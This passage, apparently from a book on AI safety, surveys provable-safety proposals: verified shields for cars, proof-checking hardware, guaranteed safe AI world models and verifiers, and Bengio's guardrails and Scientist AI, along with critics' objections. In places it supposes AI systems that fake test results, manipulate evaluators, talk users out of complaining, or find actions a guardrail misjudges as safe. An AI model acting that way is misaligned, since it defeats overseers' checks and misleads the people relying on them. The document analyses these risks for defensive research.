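The fallback has to be safe from every state in which the shield might switch to it. Stopping works for a car on an empty road, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback must be a second controller with its own proof. Ammann's plan includes systems like this, in which a certificate covers the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller.

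Shields can also be too cautious. In traffic, a rule that treats the car ahead as a stationary obstacle would require a 50-metre gap at 20 m/s. The gap can be halved to 25 metres if the car ahead is assumed to travel at the same speed and brake no harder than 8 m/s², because it then needs at least 25 metres to stop. The braking assumption fails if the car ahead hits a parked lorry and stops almost at once.

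### A proposal for provably safe self-driving cars

In 2017, the company Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules built on calculations like these. On a residential street, for instance, a car must be able to accelerate for its full reaction time, then brake, and still stay 50 centimetres away from a pedestrian.

In 2024, an advocate of provable safety proposed a complete safety argument built around RSS. The car would run on a verified kernel such as seL4, and the failure rates of its sensors would be measured. A neural network would drive, and a gate made of verified code, in effect a shield, would block any command that broke the rules. In the first version of the proposal, the advocate claimed that if everyone on the road followed the rules, such cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong.

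Critics called this plainly false. The road might be more slippery than the car estimates, or the software might misread the road's layout even when every sensor works. Pedestrians also don't follow RSS. The advocate replied that RSS is about not *causing* accidents, changed "have" to "cause" in the proposal, and added exceptions for events such as meteorites and pedestrians jumping out in front of a car.

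The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it requires a definition of fault. If a car slides on spilled oil, the cause might be the car's speed, the lorry that spilled the oil or the city that failed to clean it up. RSS settles such questions by defining reasonable behaviour, and its proof holds within those definitions. Such a proof may be what a manufacturer facing a lawsuit needs, but it is less useful to a pedestrian, whose risk also depends on how often people behave in ways the definitions exclude.

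Another critic expected that any gate would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or allow actions that nobody had proved safe. The advocate thought that right of way and following distances were simple to check, and that the gate would mostly need to limit speed. Both seem partly right. On a motorway, a gap of 25 to 50 metres is tolerable. But if a pedestrian might step out 3 metres ahead at any moment, a car with the brakes described above is guaranteed to stop in time only at 3.5 m/s (13 km/h) or less. Driving faster past a busy pavement requires assuming that pedestrians usually stay on it.

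### The distance comes from a learned component

All these proofs treat the distance d as known. In the car-following benchmark, the network receives the exact distance and relative speed as inputs. A real car must estimate them from cameras, radar and lidar, usually with a learned detector.

A small error in d does little harm if engineers know its limit. If the detector never overestimates a distance by more than 5%, the car can start braking at a measured 52.5 metres instead of 50. But if the detector misses a pedestrian completely, the gate treats the road as empty and lets the network drive at full speed. No safety margin corrects this, and engineers can only estimate how often it happens by testing the detector.

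A gate could treat every part of the road as blocked until the sensors show that it is clear. This would help with blind corners and fog. If the sensors covered only 40 metres ahead, the gate would limit the car to 17.7 m/s. But the system would still have to classify each stretch of road as clear or blocked, and that classification can also be wrong.

One critic of the proposal, a machine-learning researcher, considered perception the main obstacle to a proof. Engineers can estimate a detector's uncertainty well in familiar conditions. The detector also has to flag unfamiliar objects, which works only if its internal features distinguish them from the objects it was trained on. He believed that nobody could guarantee this for unanticipated objects. The car also has to predict movement, and toddlers, kangaroos and riders of newly invented scooters all move differently. He concluded that safety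 in an open world can't be proved.

The advocate agreed with this in general but maintained that the narrower goal of a car that doesn't cause accidents was still achievable. He also accepted the researcher's suggestion to call the approach "provable safety modulo assumptions", which would let people measure progress by how far they can reduce the assumptions. Engineers can already do this for brakes and road surfaces by measuring the equipment and planning for the worst grip they expect. Planning for the worst case is much harder with a detector, because it may report a clear road while someone is standing on it.

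## The proposal to require a proof before an AI system may act

The gate in the self-driving car checks every command against a fixed set of rules. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes gates like this for every machine that an AI could use to do serious harm, including DNA synthesisers, military drones and the chips that run AI programs. Each machine would act only after checking a proof that the action is safe.

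### Proof against a more intelligent opponent

Tegmark and Omohundro expect some future AI systems to be more intelligent than people, and some of these to be hostile or to work for hostile people. They assume such an opponent will find any flaw, including those that tests missed. It could also fake test results or manipulate the people who judge them. But even a highly intelligent AI can't produce a valid proof of a false statement, so people could check and accept a safety proof from an AI they don't trust at all, as in vericoding.

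Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough, because a system without a safety proof must have a flaw. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which doesn't cover every true statement about programs, but they fill this gap by adding that real computers have only a finite number of states. If a machine can never reach a dangerous state, a complete list of the states it can reach is a proof. But that list may be far too long to write down, since a machine with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states. When engineers can't find a proof, the system may have a flaw, or it may be safe for reasons that nobody can state briefly.

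A flaw can also be too hard to exploit. Anyone could in principle log in to a computer by guessing its random 256-bit key, so the statement "nobody can log in without being given the key" is false and can't be proved. But at a trillion guesses a second, the search would take far longer than the age of the universe. Tegmark and Omohundro's own gates would check cryptographic signatures, which are secure only if forging them is hard, and nobody has proved that it is. They make a good case that proof is the strongest defence against an intelligent opponent, but they don't show that every other defence will fail.

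### Hardware that checks proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to synthesise its DNA and release it from drones. Their proposal could stop the attack at several points. Chips would not run an uncertified AI program, the synthesiser would not make DNA without a proof that it was safe, and the drones would not fly.

Tegmark and Omohundro use the term *provably compliant hardware* for a device controlled by a *provable contract*, a formal rule that secure hardware checks before the device acts. The contract might require a valid signature, or a program that carries its own proof, like Necula and Lee's packet filters. A *meta-contract* sets the rules for changing other contracts, such as by a vote. Tegmark and Omohundro would first apply these contracts to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to AI chips and the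 factories that make them. They don't want to leave such decisions to a few officials, whom an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail.

An attacker might target the device itself instead of its software. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack that hides an extra capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door, and a proof about the chip's software would not reveal it. They propose a device that has sensors for heat, radiation and movement and erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. They acknowledge that an attacker could then disable the device by setting off its sensors. This hardware was still an aspiration in 2023, when they listed proving that a device would detect every physically possible attack as a research challenge.

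The plan also needs almost everyone to take part, since anyone with an unrestricted chip could run an unproved AI. Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard that binds every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware. They compare it to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the rules automatically. They also expect most of the approved programs to be ordinary code extracted from neural networks, and concede that AI may not be able to write down its own knowledge until it is about as capable as people. Some researchers think that would be too late.

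### Guaranteed safe AI and its three parts

Dalrymple and colleagues, whose 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposed a broader scheme in 2024. They accept bounds on the probability of harm as well as strict proofs, and they recommend their approach as part of a portfolio, not as the only path. One of their precedents is bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. (That theory was engineering science, which is less strict than formal proof.)

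Under the proposal, an AI system is guaranteed safe if a verifier has produced a quantitative guarantee that the system meets a specification relative to a world model. The specification has to express how much risk society accepts, ideally as decided through public deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computation.

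In the formal version, the specification ψ takes a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model m, and gives a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. This might be the probability that a car never hits anyone. The verifier calculates or estimates the number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in an agreed range, such as above 0.999999. For each state and action, m gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next, which lets it cover things that nobody can predict. For example, the model could allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 m/s without assigning probabilities to the directions, and the guarantee would then have to hold for every such movement.

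Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The three scales are separate, so entries in the same row are not equally strong.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Judgments by a pool of people | Improvised tests |
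| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models fully audited by experts | Handwritten rules for limited properties | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical formulas in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
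| 5 | None, because the property must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people want, in every context | Full coverage in the limit, with a search guided by internal states |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked at any time |
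| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

Engineers already write world models by hand for some aircraft controllers, but models of an economy or of human users would have to be at least partly learned. One system can use a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues think that an understandable world model may be easier to build than an understandable AI. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than any description of how to play well. But someone who knows only the rules needs an enormous calculation to find out whether a move is safe.

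Specifications get harder to write as a system's job gets broader. If a chatbot were forbidden to give advice that it *believes* to be harmful, the verifier would not have to predict the advice's effects on people, but it would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. A measurable substitute such as "no user complains" may work until a capable AI optimises for it, perhaps by talking users out of complaining. Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, because an AI that must make a risk as small as possible always has a reason to do more, while one that must keep it below one in a million can stop when it gets there.

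They count a verifier as strong only at levels 8 to 10. A search that would cover every input if it ran forever gives little assurance today unless someone knows how much it has left to check. But their definition accepts guarantees that hold only in the limit, so it seems a system could qualify as guaranteed safe without a strong verifier.

In 2024, strong verification required a lot of specialist labour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested automating it with an AI that learned only mathematics and computer science and interacted only with a theorem prover, so that it would know little about the world and have few ways to affect it. General-purpose models have since learned to find very hard proofs, so they can supply this labour, but their training and interactions are not restricted in this way.

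### The parts applied to a DNA synthesiser

One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI that screens orders for a DNA synthesiser. Its specification requires it to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept those with beneficial uses. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each order, the AI must verify that the risk of a harmful application stays below a conservative limit.

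The paper doesn't give a number for the limit, which would have to depend on the number of orders. If the verifier proves that each order has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of enabling serious harm, and the industry fills a million orders a year, the total risk is at most 0.1% a year. This bound holds even if the risks aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. Regulators can then debate whether 0.1% is acceptable, which is the kind of public oversight Dalrymple and colleagues hope for.

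The choice of specification determines how much biology the world model must contain. A rule that no order may closely match an entry on a list of known pathogens is a level 3 specification. A program can check this rule by comparing the letters of the sequences, with hardly any world model, but the list can't include a pathogen nobody has seen before. Covering new pathogens requires a model that predicts from a sequence what the resulting molecule will do in a human body. If scientists train that model on data, the proof is about the model's predictions, and it protects people only as far as those predictions are right.

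### Allowing for errors in the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. Suppose that a proof shows a policy to be safe for n steps according to the world model, and that at each step the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, given that it has been right so far. The policy is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million and n is a million, the chance of staying safe throughout is about 37%. A controller that issues ten commands a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. To be 99% sure of safety for that long, engineers would need an ε of about one in 100 million.

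These figures are minimums, because a wrong model doesn't always cause an accident. For example, a car may have a wrong estimate of its grip on an empty road and hit nothing. Engineers can also watch for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a backup controller, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, or authorise the system for a short period at a time. The minimum for a run of 10,000 steps is 99%, but 100 such runs in a row bring it back to 37% unless people use the breaks to find and correct errors.

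The formula also needs a value for ε, which deduction alone doesn't supply. By the 3/n rule, supporting an ε of one in a million takes three million checked steps without an error. A guarantee based on a proof can therefore still depend on testing.

Some critics doubt that anyone can model the world accurately enough to prove that an AI's actions are safe. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where people know less. They also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict their results, which implies that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This second argument is less convincing, because an attacker has to predict the results of only one plan and can adjust it along the way, while a verifier needs a model that is right about every action it permits.

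Their broadest reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". A regulator can then read the model and dispute it, but companies that rely on testing or training don't have to write their assumptions down. They also argue that most other methods, like theirs, need a formal specification of what the AI should aim for.

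This seems right as a reply to anyone who thinks testing avoids the problem. But making a world model's assumptions explicit doesn't make them more likely to be true, and it helps only if people can read them. The car's braking gate relies on a few assumptions, such as a minimum grip, which an engineer can measure. The assumptions of a black-box simulator at level 1 are spread over millions of parameters and are no more explicit than those of the AI it is supposed to check.

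### Acting on the most pessimistic plausible theory

Bengio's own research tries to do without a single trusted world model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee in which each member has a different theory of the world. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. A majority could outvote the member with the correct theory and approve a disastrous action. But the committee's highest estimate of harm is never lower than the correct member's estimate, so an action is safe enough if even the most pessimistic member considers it safe enough.

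A large committee will nearly always include someone who predicts disaster, so the method ignores theories that the data have made very implausible. Each theory starts with a weight, its *prior* probability, and the weight rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts each new observation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, however long the process runs. (The proof resembles the argument about the gambler who plays only fair games.)

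The guardrail ranks the theories by weight. It keeps each theory that has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail always keeps the true theory, and so

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps.

This holds for every action at every time, even if conditions change, as long as the true theory describes how they change.

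For example, suppose theory A has 90% of the weight and gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, B has 9.9% and gives 1%, and C has 0.1% and gives 40%. The weighted average is 0.23%, so a guardrail that used the average and allowed risks up to 1% would permit the action. If δ is 5% and the true theory's prior is at least 2%, α must be below 0.001. With α at 0.0005, the guardrail keeps C, sets the bound at 40% and blocks the action, so the action's benefits are lost because of a theory that is probably false.

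The method can also guard against tampering with the record of harm. While the record is accurate, the theories "harm occurred" and "somebody recorded harm" fit the data equally well, so no amount of such data can distinguish the correct theory from the other. A guardrail set cautiously enough keeps both theories. If the correct one counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

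The theorem requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero, and choosing α requires some idea of how large that prior is. These requirements are hard to meet for a theory of the real world. If priors halve with each extra bit of description, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. A guardrail that allowed for priors this small would have to account for almost any disaster anyone could describe.

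Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten options and 1,024 possible rules for how they pay. The player could choose up to 25 times, but the machine exploded if a reward was too high. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the player rarely died and earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked very little and the player often died. For values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average. All the rules started with equal weight, so 95% confidence requires an α below 0.00005, where the guardrail presumably blocks almost everything.

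Even a guardrail that used the true rule let many players die when it allowed a risk of up to 10% per choice. If all 25 choices carried that risk, the chance of an explosion would be 93%. The risk allowed for each action therefore has to be much lower than the total risk people will accept.

Nobody can calculate the weights of all the theories for realistic problems, so Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate them. The estimates will contain errors, and an AI that proposes actions might learn to find unsafe actions that the network rates as safe. Bengio and colleagues list both as open problems.

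### An AI that only predicts

An estimator with its own goals would be worse, because it could approve harmful actions on purpose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, a system that only generates theories and calculates the probabilities of answers. It is meant to be *non-agentic*, meaning that it doesn't choose its outputs to bring anything about. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, reports that LawZero had US$30 million at its launch in June 2025 and more than US$35 million by August.

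*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed safety argument for the central component, the Predictor. The Predictor's training data would separate facts from claims. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company states that its product is safe. The data would record only that the company said so, and the Predictor would estimate separately whether the product is safe. Separating facts from claims is meant to keep the Predictor from imitating people, including their goals and deceptions.

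Training would also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. A forecaster rewarded whenever its published forecasts come true could learn to predict bank runs because such predictions can cause them. The Predictor would learn from a fixed set of past data. Separate, openly written code would use its estimates as a guardrail, comparing the odds of harm if an answer is released with the odds if it is withheld.

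The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount even behind the guardrail:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into groups with similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

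The proof takes only a few lines, because C is defined as the limit that the theorem needs. The argument for safety depends on whether C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect C to be small because training gives no reward for harmful outcomes, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. For R, they imagine a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrong approvals for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all of them.

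They call this figure illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the example gives little reason to think that R is tiny. A Predictor that underestimated the harm of slow, friendly manipulation could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one Predictor in 1,000 had that bias, R could be about one in 1,000, even without any hidden goal or plan. Researchers could test whether R is small by looking for dangerous Predictors among many training runs. Finding many would refute the claim, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finding none would not prove it.

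The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, errors caused by too little data or computation, or the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor. *AI Safety* therefore treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, to be combined with other controls that are at least partly independent of it.

LawZero now has far more money to test these ideas. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating the main components. In September, the governments of Canada and Germany awarded it CAN$300 million (US$216 million), according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). When the safety argument appeared in July, the procedure for separating facts from claims had requirements but no finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues left it to future experiments to show whether a Predictor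 trained this way would understand questions as people intend them.

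## How a valid proof can fail to hold in the world

A DNA synthesiser could come with a flawless proof that it will never make a dangerous pathogen, and then make one. The proof would still be correct, but it would be about a model of the machine and of human biology, and the model could be wrong. In August 2024, a critic of Tegmark and Omohundro and of Dalrymple and colleagues argued that proofs would not give strong protection against the most serious AI threats in the near future. He gave five reasons:

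1. Proofs are about symbols. For a physical system, they give at best a guarantee about a rough approximation, over a short period.
2. The most serious threats, such as new pathogens and disinformation, are too complex to model.
3. Even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough.
4. AI will not help much with the modelling until it is superintelligent, which will be too late.
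5. Without intensive and continuous inspection, nobody can tell whether the machine in front of them is the one in the proof.

Omohundro and others replied in a long online discussion. Much of the disagreement was about which property anyone was proposing to prove.

### Proofs are about symbols

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the landing would succeed, since a short circuit could still have ruined it. According to the critic, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software faults account for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

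Omohundro replied that engineering models are much better than "rough approximations". The world has about five million bridges, some of them centuries old, and engineers design new ones with equations, tables of material properties and rules that rarely fail. An AI could design a bridge and prove in Lean that the design follows those rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer. Another participant objected that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule but still falls down. Omohundro accepted that today's rules probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary and called for stricter ones, but a proof checker can't determine what those rules should be.

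Participants also discussed a container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed a bridge in Baltimore. A proof that the ship keeps its power is trivial if the model is a circuit diagram, where a power supply never fails, and impossibly long if the model includes every atom in the ship. One participant doubted that any level of detail in between was obviously right. Omohundro answered that engineers can't prevent every physical failure, but can put limits on how likely failures are and how much damage they do. That is a reasonable aim, though the probabilities have to come from measurements of real generators.

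### What known physics can provide

The critic had written that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro disagreed, citing the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in everyday life. Experiments have tested the theory up to energies of about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than 10.

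This is a good answer to an older objection. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that the next revision of physics might make a safety proof based on current physics irrelevant. If Carroll is right, a revision would change what physicists believe about black holes and the early universe, but not about DNA synthesisers. Dalrymple and colleagues would also have the specification require the system to stay within conditions where the theory is known to be accurate.

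A sceptic in the discussion made the more damaging point that hardly anyone can calculate everyday events from these laws. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not work out in practice how it freezes under pressure. Physicists get from particles to materials by making different approximations for each problem, which they choose with the help of measurements. A participant who had worked on molecular simulations defended Carroll, arguing that physicists usually know what each approximation leaves out and that a computer with unlimited power would get the freezing point right. But this participant probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification. A verifier has to be able to calculate what follows from the laws, and knowing the laws isn't enough for that.

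Omohundro pointed out that a proof doesn't always require a simulation. Take a weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k. Its total energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², never changes, and neither term can be negative, so its distance x from the resting point can never exceed √(2E/k). Proving this doesn't require calculating where the weight is at any moment. The barrier function for the braking car works the same way. But this kind of proof requires finding a quantity that stays within limits, and nobody has found one for a virus in a human body.

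An attacker can also exploit physical effects that the proof doesn't model. In the Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells so often that electrical interference changes the contents of their neighbours. Proofs about software normally assume that memory keeps its contents, so they don't rule this out. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. Omohundro proposes modelling the chip's electrical behaviour too, and then rewriting programs so that they provably never produce the dangerous access patterns. This would be real progress because it replaces one assumption with a more basic one, but the proof would still depend on an assumption about the electrical model. Tegmark and Omohundro list among their unsolved problems how to bound the error that comes from treating a physical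 device as a computation.

### Harmless DNA and listed DNA

The critic's main example was DNA synthesis. He argued that a verifier would have to simulate a new virus and a person's body over several years to predict exactly what the virus would do to that person. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell with two billion atoms. He thought this was about the limit of simulation at the time. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

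Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that proving that DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what all of human DNA does.

A defender of the proposals called this a straw man, because nobody needs to simulate a body to check whether a machine is making a known pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues do make this narrower claim, since they list synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the tasks that need no complex specification. But their example of an AI that screens DNA orders depends on the broader claim that a verifier can limit the risk of any sequence. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and describe a design AI that would produce only what was "provably safe for humans". So both papers make the claim that the critic attacked.

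In the discussion, Omohundro defended only the narrow claim that the machine would provably refuse any sequence without a cryptographic signature. A government database or a committee would approve and sign the sequences. He agreed that nobody can yet tell automatically whether a sequence is harmful, but said this was no reason to let machines make whatever people ask for.

| Property to prove | What the model must cover | What could still go wrong | Who proposes it |
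|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence the machine makes is below a risk limit | The effects of any sequence on people | The biology is wrong | Dalrymple and colleagues, as an application of their framework |
| The machine refuses listed pathogens | The machine and the rule for comparing sequences | A pathogen is not on the list | Dalrymple and colleagues, as an early success |
| The machine makes only signed sequences | The machine and the signature check | Somebody signs a dangerous sequence | Omohundro, in the discussion |

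The two narrow properties are realistic to prove because people make the biological judgments separately, when they write the list or decide what to sign. Requiring signatures also blocks pathogens missing from the list, but researchers would need approval for every new sequence, and approvers would often have to judge things that no model can predict.

Lists also go out of date. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening programs on AI-altered versions of proteins of concern, after all four had recently been patched to cope with such alterations. Two detected even short fragments reliably, and the other two improved after a further upgrade. Horvitz considers the tools effective but thinks other approaches are urgently needed as AI advances. A proof that a machine follows its list would have been equally valid before and after the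 patches, even though the protection differed.

Even the people who work on DNA screening set their goals in terms of tests. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic attempts to get past them. Meeting these goals would still leave room for many failures. A proof that one supplier's software follows its rules could prevent some of these, but it wouldn't affect suppliers that don't screen.

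The critic also doubted that weaker guarantees would be worth having, since a machine with a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen is hardly reassuring, particularly if someone is trying to misuse it. Others pointed out that guaranteed safe AI accepts bounds on probabilities, and a bound of one in a billion per order would certainly be worth having. But the critic expected even a weak bound to require nearly as much simulation as a strong one. Nobody in the discussion described a model that would give either bound for new sequences.

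Hatfield-Dodds says the proponents of the whole framework haven't solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit". They now have to convince people that the world model matches the world, and he would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He is right about the broad DNA claim, where the model would already have to contain nearly everything people wanted to know. Replacing one problem with another can help, though, if the new one is easier. It is easier to check whether a machine verifies signatures than whether a molecule is harmless. A proof about the signature check would also let people spend their time deciding what to sign.

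### Harm to systems that nobody has described

Omohundro's most general reply was that engineers should design systems for verification. A participant who admired verified code thought that this wasn't enough. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, or that it resists a wide range of attacks. But suppose a database server somewhere on the internet has an undiscovered bug that a particular series of ordinary requests triggers. A proof that a program never triggers the bug would need a specification that describes the server, its bug, and every other system the program might reach. A specification that forbids the program to affect anything would be easy to write, but it would make the program useless.

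Omohundro's stated aim of protecting infrastructure from AI offers a way round this, because the proof then has to be about the server. Its owners know its code, and they can try to prove that no series of requests makes it misbehave, without knowing anything about the programs that send them. This would work only for systems that somebody has rebuilt and verified, and Omohundro expects people to replace insecure systems on a large scale only after serious AI attacks. The approach also doesn't carry over to biology, because engineers can't redesign the human body to withstand any virus the way they can redesign a server to withstand any input. For DNA, the proof must still be about the machine that makes it.

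Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete. Let O be whether an outcome is really harmful, and let H(O) be the uncertainty about it, measured in bits. Let I be the specification. The information that the specification carries about harm is then less than the whole:

I(O; I) < H(O).

Information theory alone shows only that the left side can't be larger than the right, so the two sides can be equal. For example, a coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a written record of the result carries the whole bit. To exclude equality, Young also assumes that harm is "external" to the specification and depends on context in ways that no finite specification captures. This is plausible, since people still can't fully specify harm in medicine after millennia of trying, but someone who rejected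 the assumption would have no reason to accept the conclusion.

A specification can also be incomplete without being unsafe. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 equally likely orders are harmful, and a rule blocks 100 orders, including all 10. The rule prevents all of the harm but also blocks 90 harmless orders. It carries only about 42% of the information about which orders are harmful, so it scores poorly on I(O; I)/H(O), the ratio Young proposes as a measure of alignment. A rule that blocked every order would score zero and be perfectly safe. A safety proof needs a specification that forbids everything harmful, even if it forbids much else. It is difficult to know that the 100 blocked orders include all 10 harmful ones, and ambiguity about harm does matter here.

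Young would rather limit what a machine can physically do. A circuit breaker trips when the current is too high, whatever the software does, and hardware could similarly limit a robot's speed, force and reach. Force is much easier to specify than harm. Such limits suit robots better than they suit chatbots or DNA synthesisers, whose output can be dangerous without being fast or strong.

### Measuring the starting conditions

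Even a perfect model of the human body would need data about an actual body. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this in a footnote. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply, so people have to infer them from data and allow cautiously for what they don't know. The critic complained that a footnote was a strange place for what is often the most difficult and expensive part of modelling. His example was a map of a fragment of human brain that scientists at Google finished in 2024. The fragment was about a millionth of a brain and its map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of a whole brain in the same detail would take up about a million times as much.

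More precise measurements may not extend a prediction by much. If small errors in the prediction double every day, they grow about a billionfold in 30 days. Measuring ten times more precisely would extend the prediction by only a little over three days.

But a proof can begin from a range of states instead of one exactly measured state, as the thermostat's proof and reachability analysis both do. In principle, a verifier could start from a range of human bodies and prove something about all of them at once. However, a range wide enough to include every person would include people with almost no immune defences, for whom many ordinary viruses are dangerous. The verifier could then prove little that was useful, as happened with the approaching spacecraft.

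For the narrow DNA properties, the starting conditions are the contents of the machine's memory and the state of its circuits. Engineers can set both themselves, so the critic's objection is much weaker for these properties.

### Whether AI can supply the missing models

The critic expected AI to get better at proving theorems but saw little evidence that it would help with modelling and specification, which he thought posed the greatest difficulties. He argued that experts had already spent millions of hours on these, and that an artificial general intelligence would at first be only another expert. Omohundro replied that specialists expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD by 2026, and that this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications.

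The forecast about theorems was, if anything, too modest, since AI has now proved results that specialists had tried and failed to prove. This also weakens the critic's argument based on the hours experts have spent, because decades of human effort on a problem are no longer good evidence that AI will be unable to solve it.

Errors in a world model are harder to find than errors in a proof. A proof checker can reject a faulty proof without any contact with the world, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and learn from each one. To check a predicted effect on the human body, someone has to run an experiment, which may take months, and if the prediction is about a dangerous pathogen, nobody should run it on people. In the discussion, one participant similarly said that vaccines need trials no matter how quickly AI designs them. Even drug approval, which Tegmark and Omohundro take as a model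 for AI regulation, depends on clinical trials, because nobody can deduce what a drug will do.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as readable programs that experts could audit. They expect accurate prediction to be the main difficulty. They also warn that learned models tend to be confidently wrong in new situations, which matter most for safety.

The 2026 evidence that AI can overcome this is much weaker than the evidence about proofs. The best model on the VeriContest benchmark was much worse at specifying small programs than at writing them, and cells are far more complicated than small programs. Part of the training method for Bengio's Predictor was still unfinished in July. AI may still be able to build trustworthy world models, but the critic's fourth reason has held up better for them than Omohundro's "floodgates" claim implies, and a faster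 prover cannot make up for a wrong premise about biology.

### Whether this is the machine in the proof

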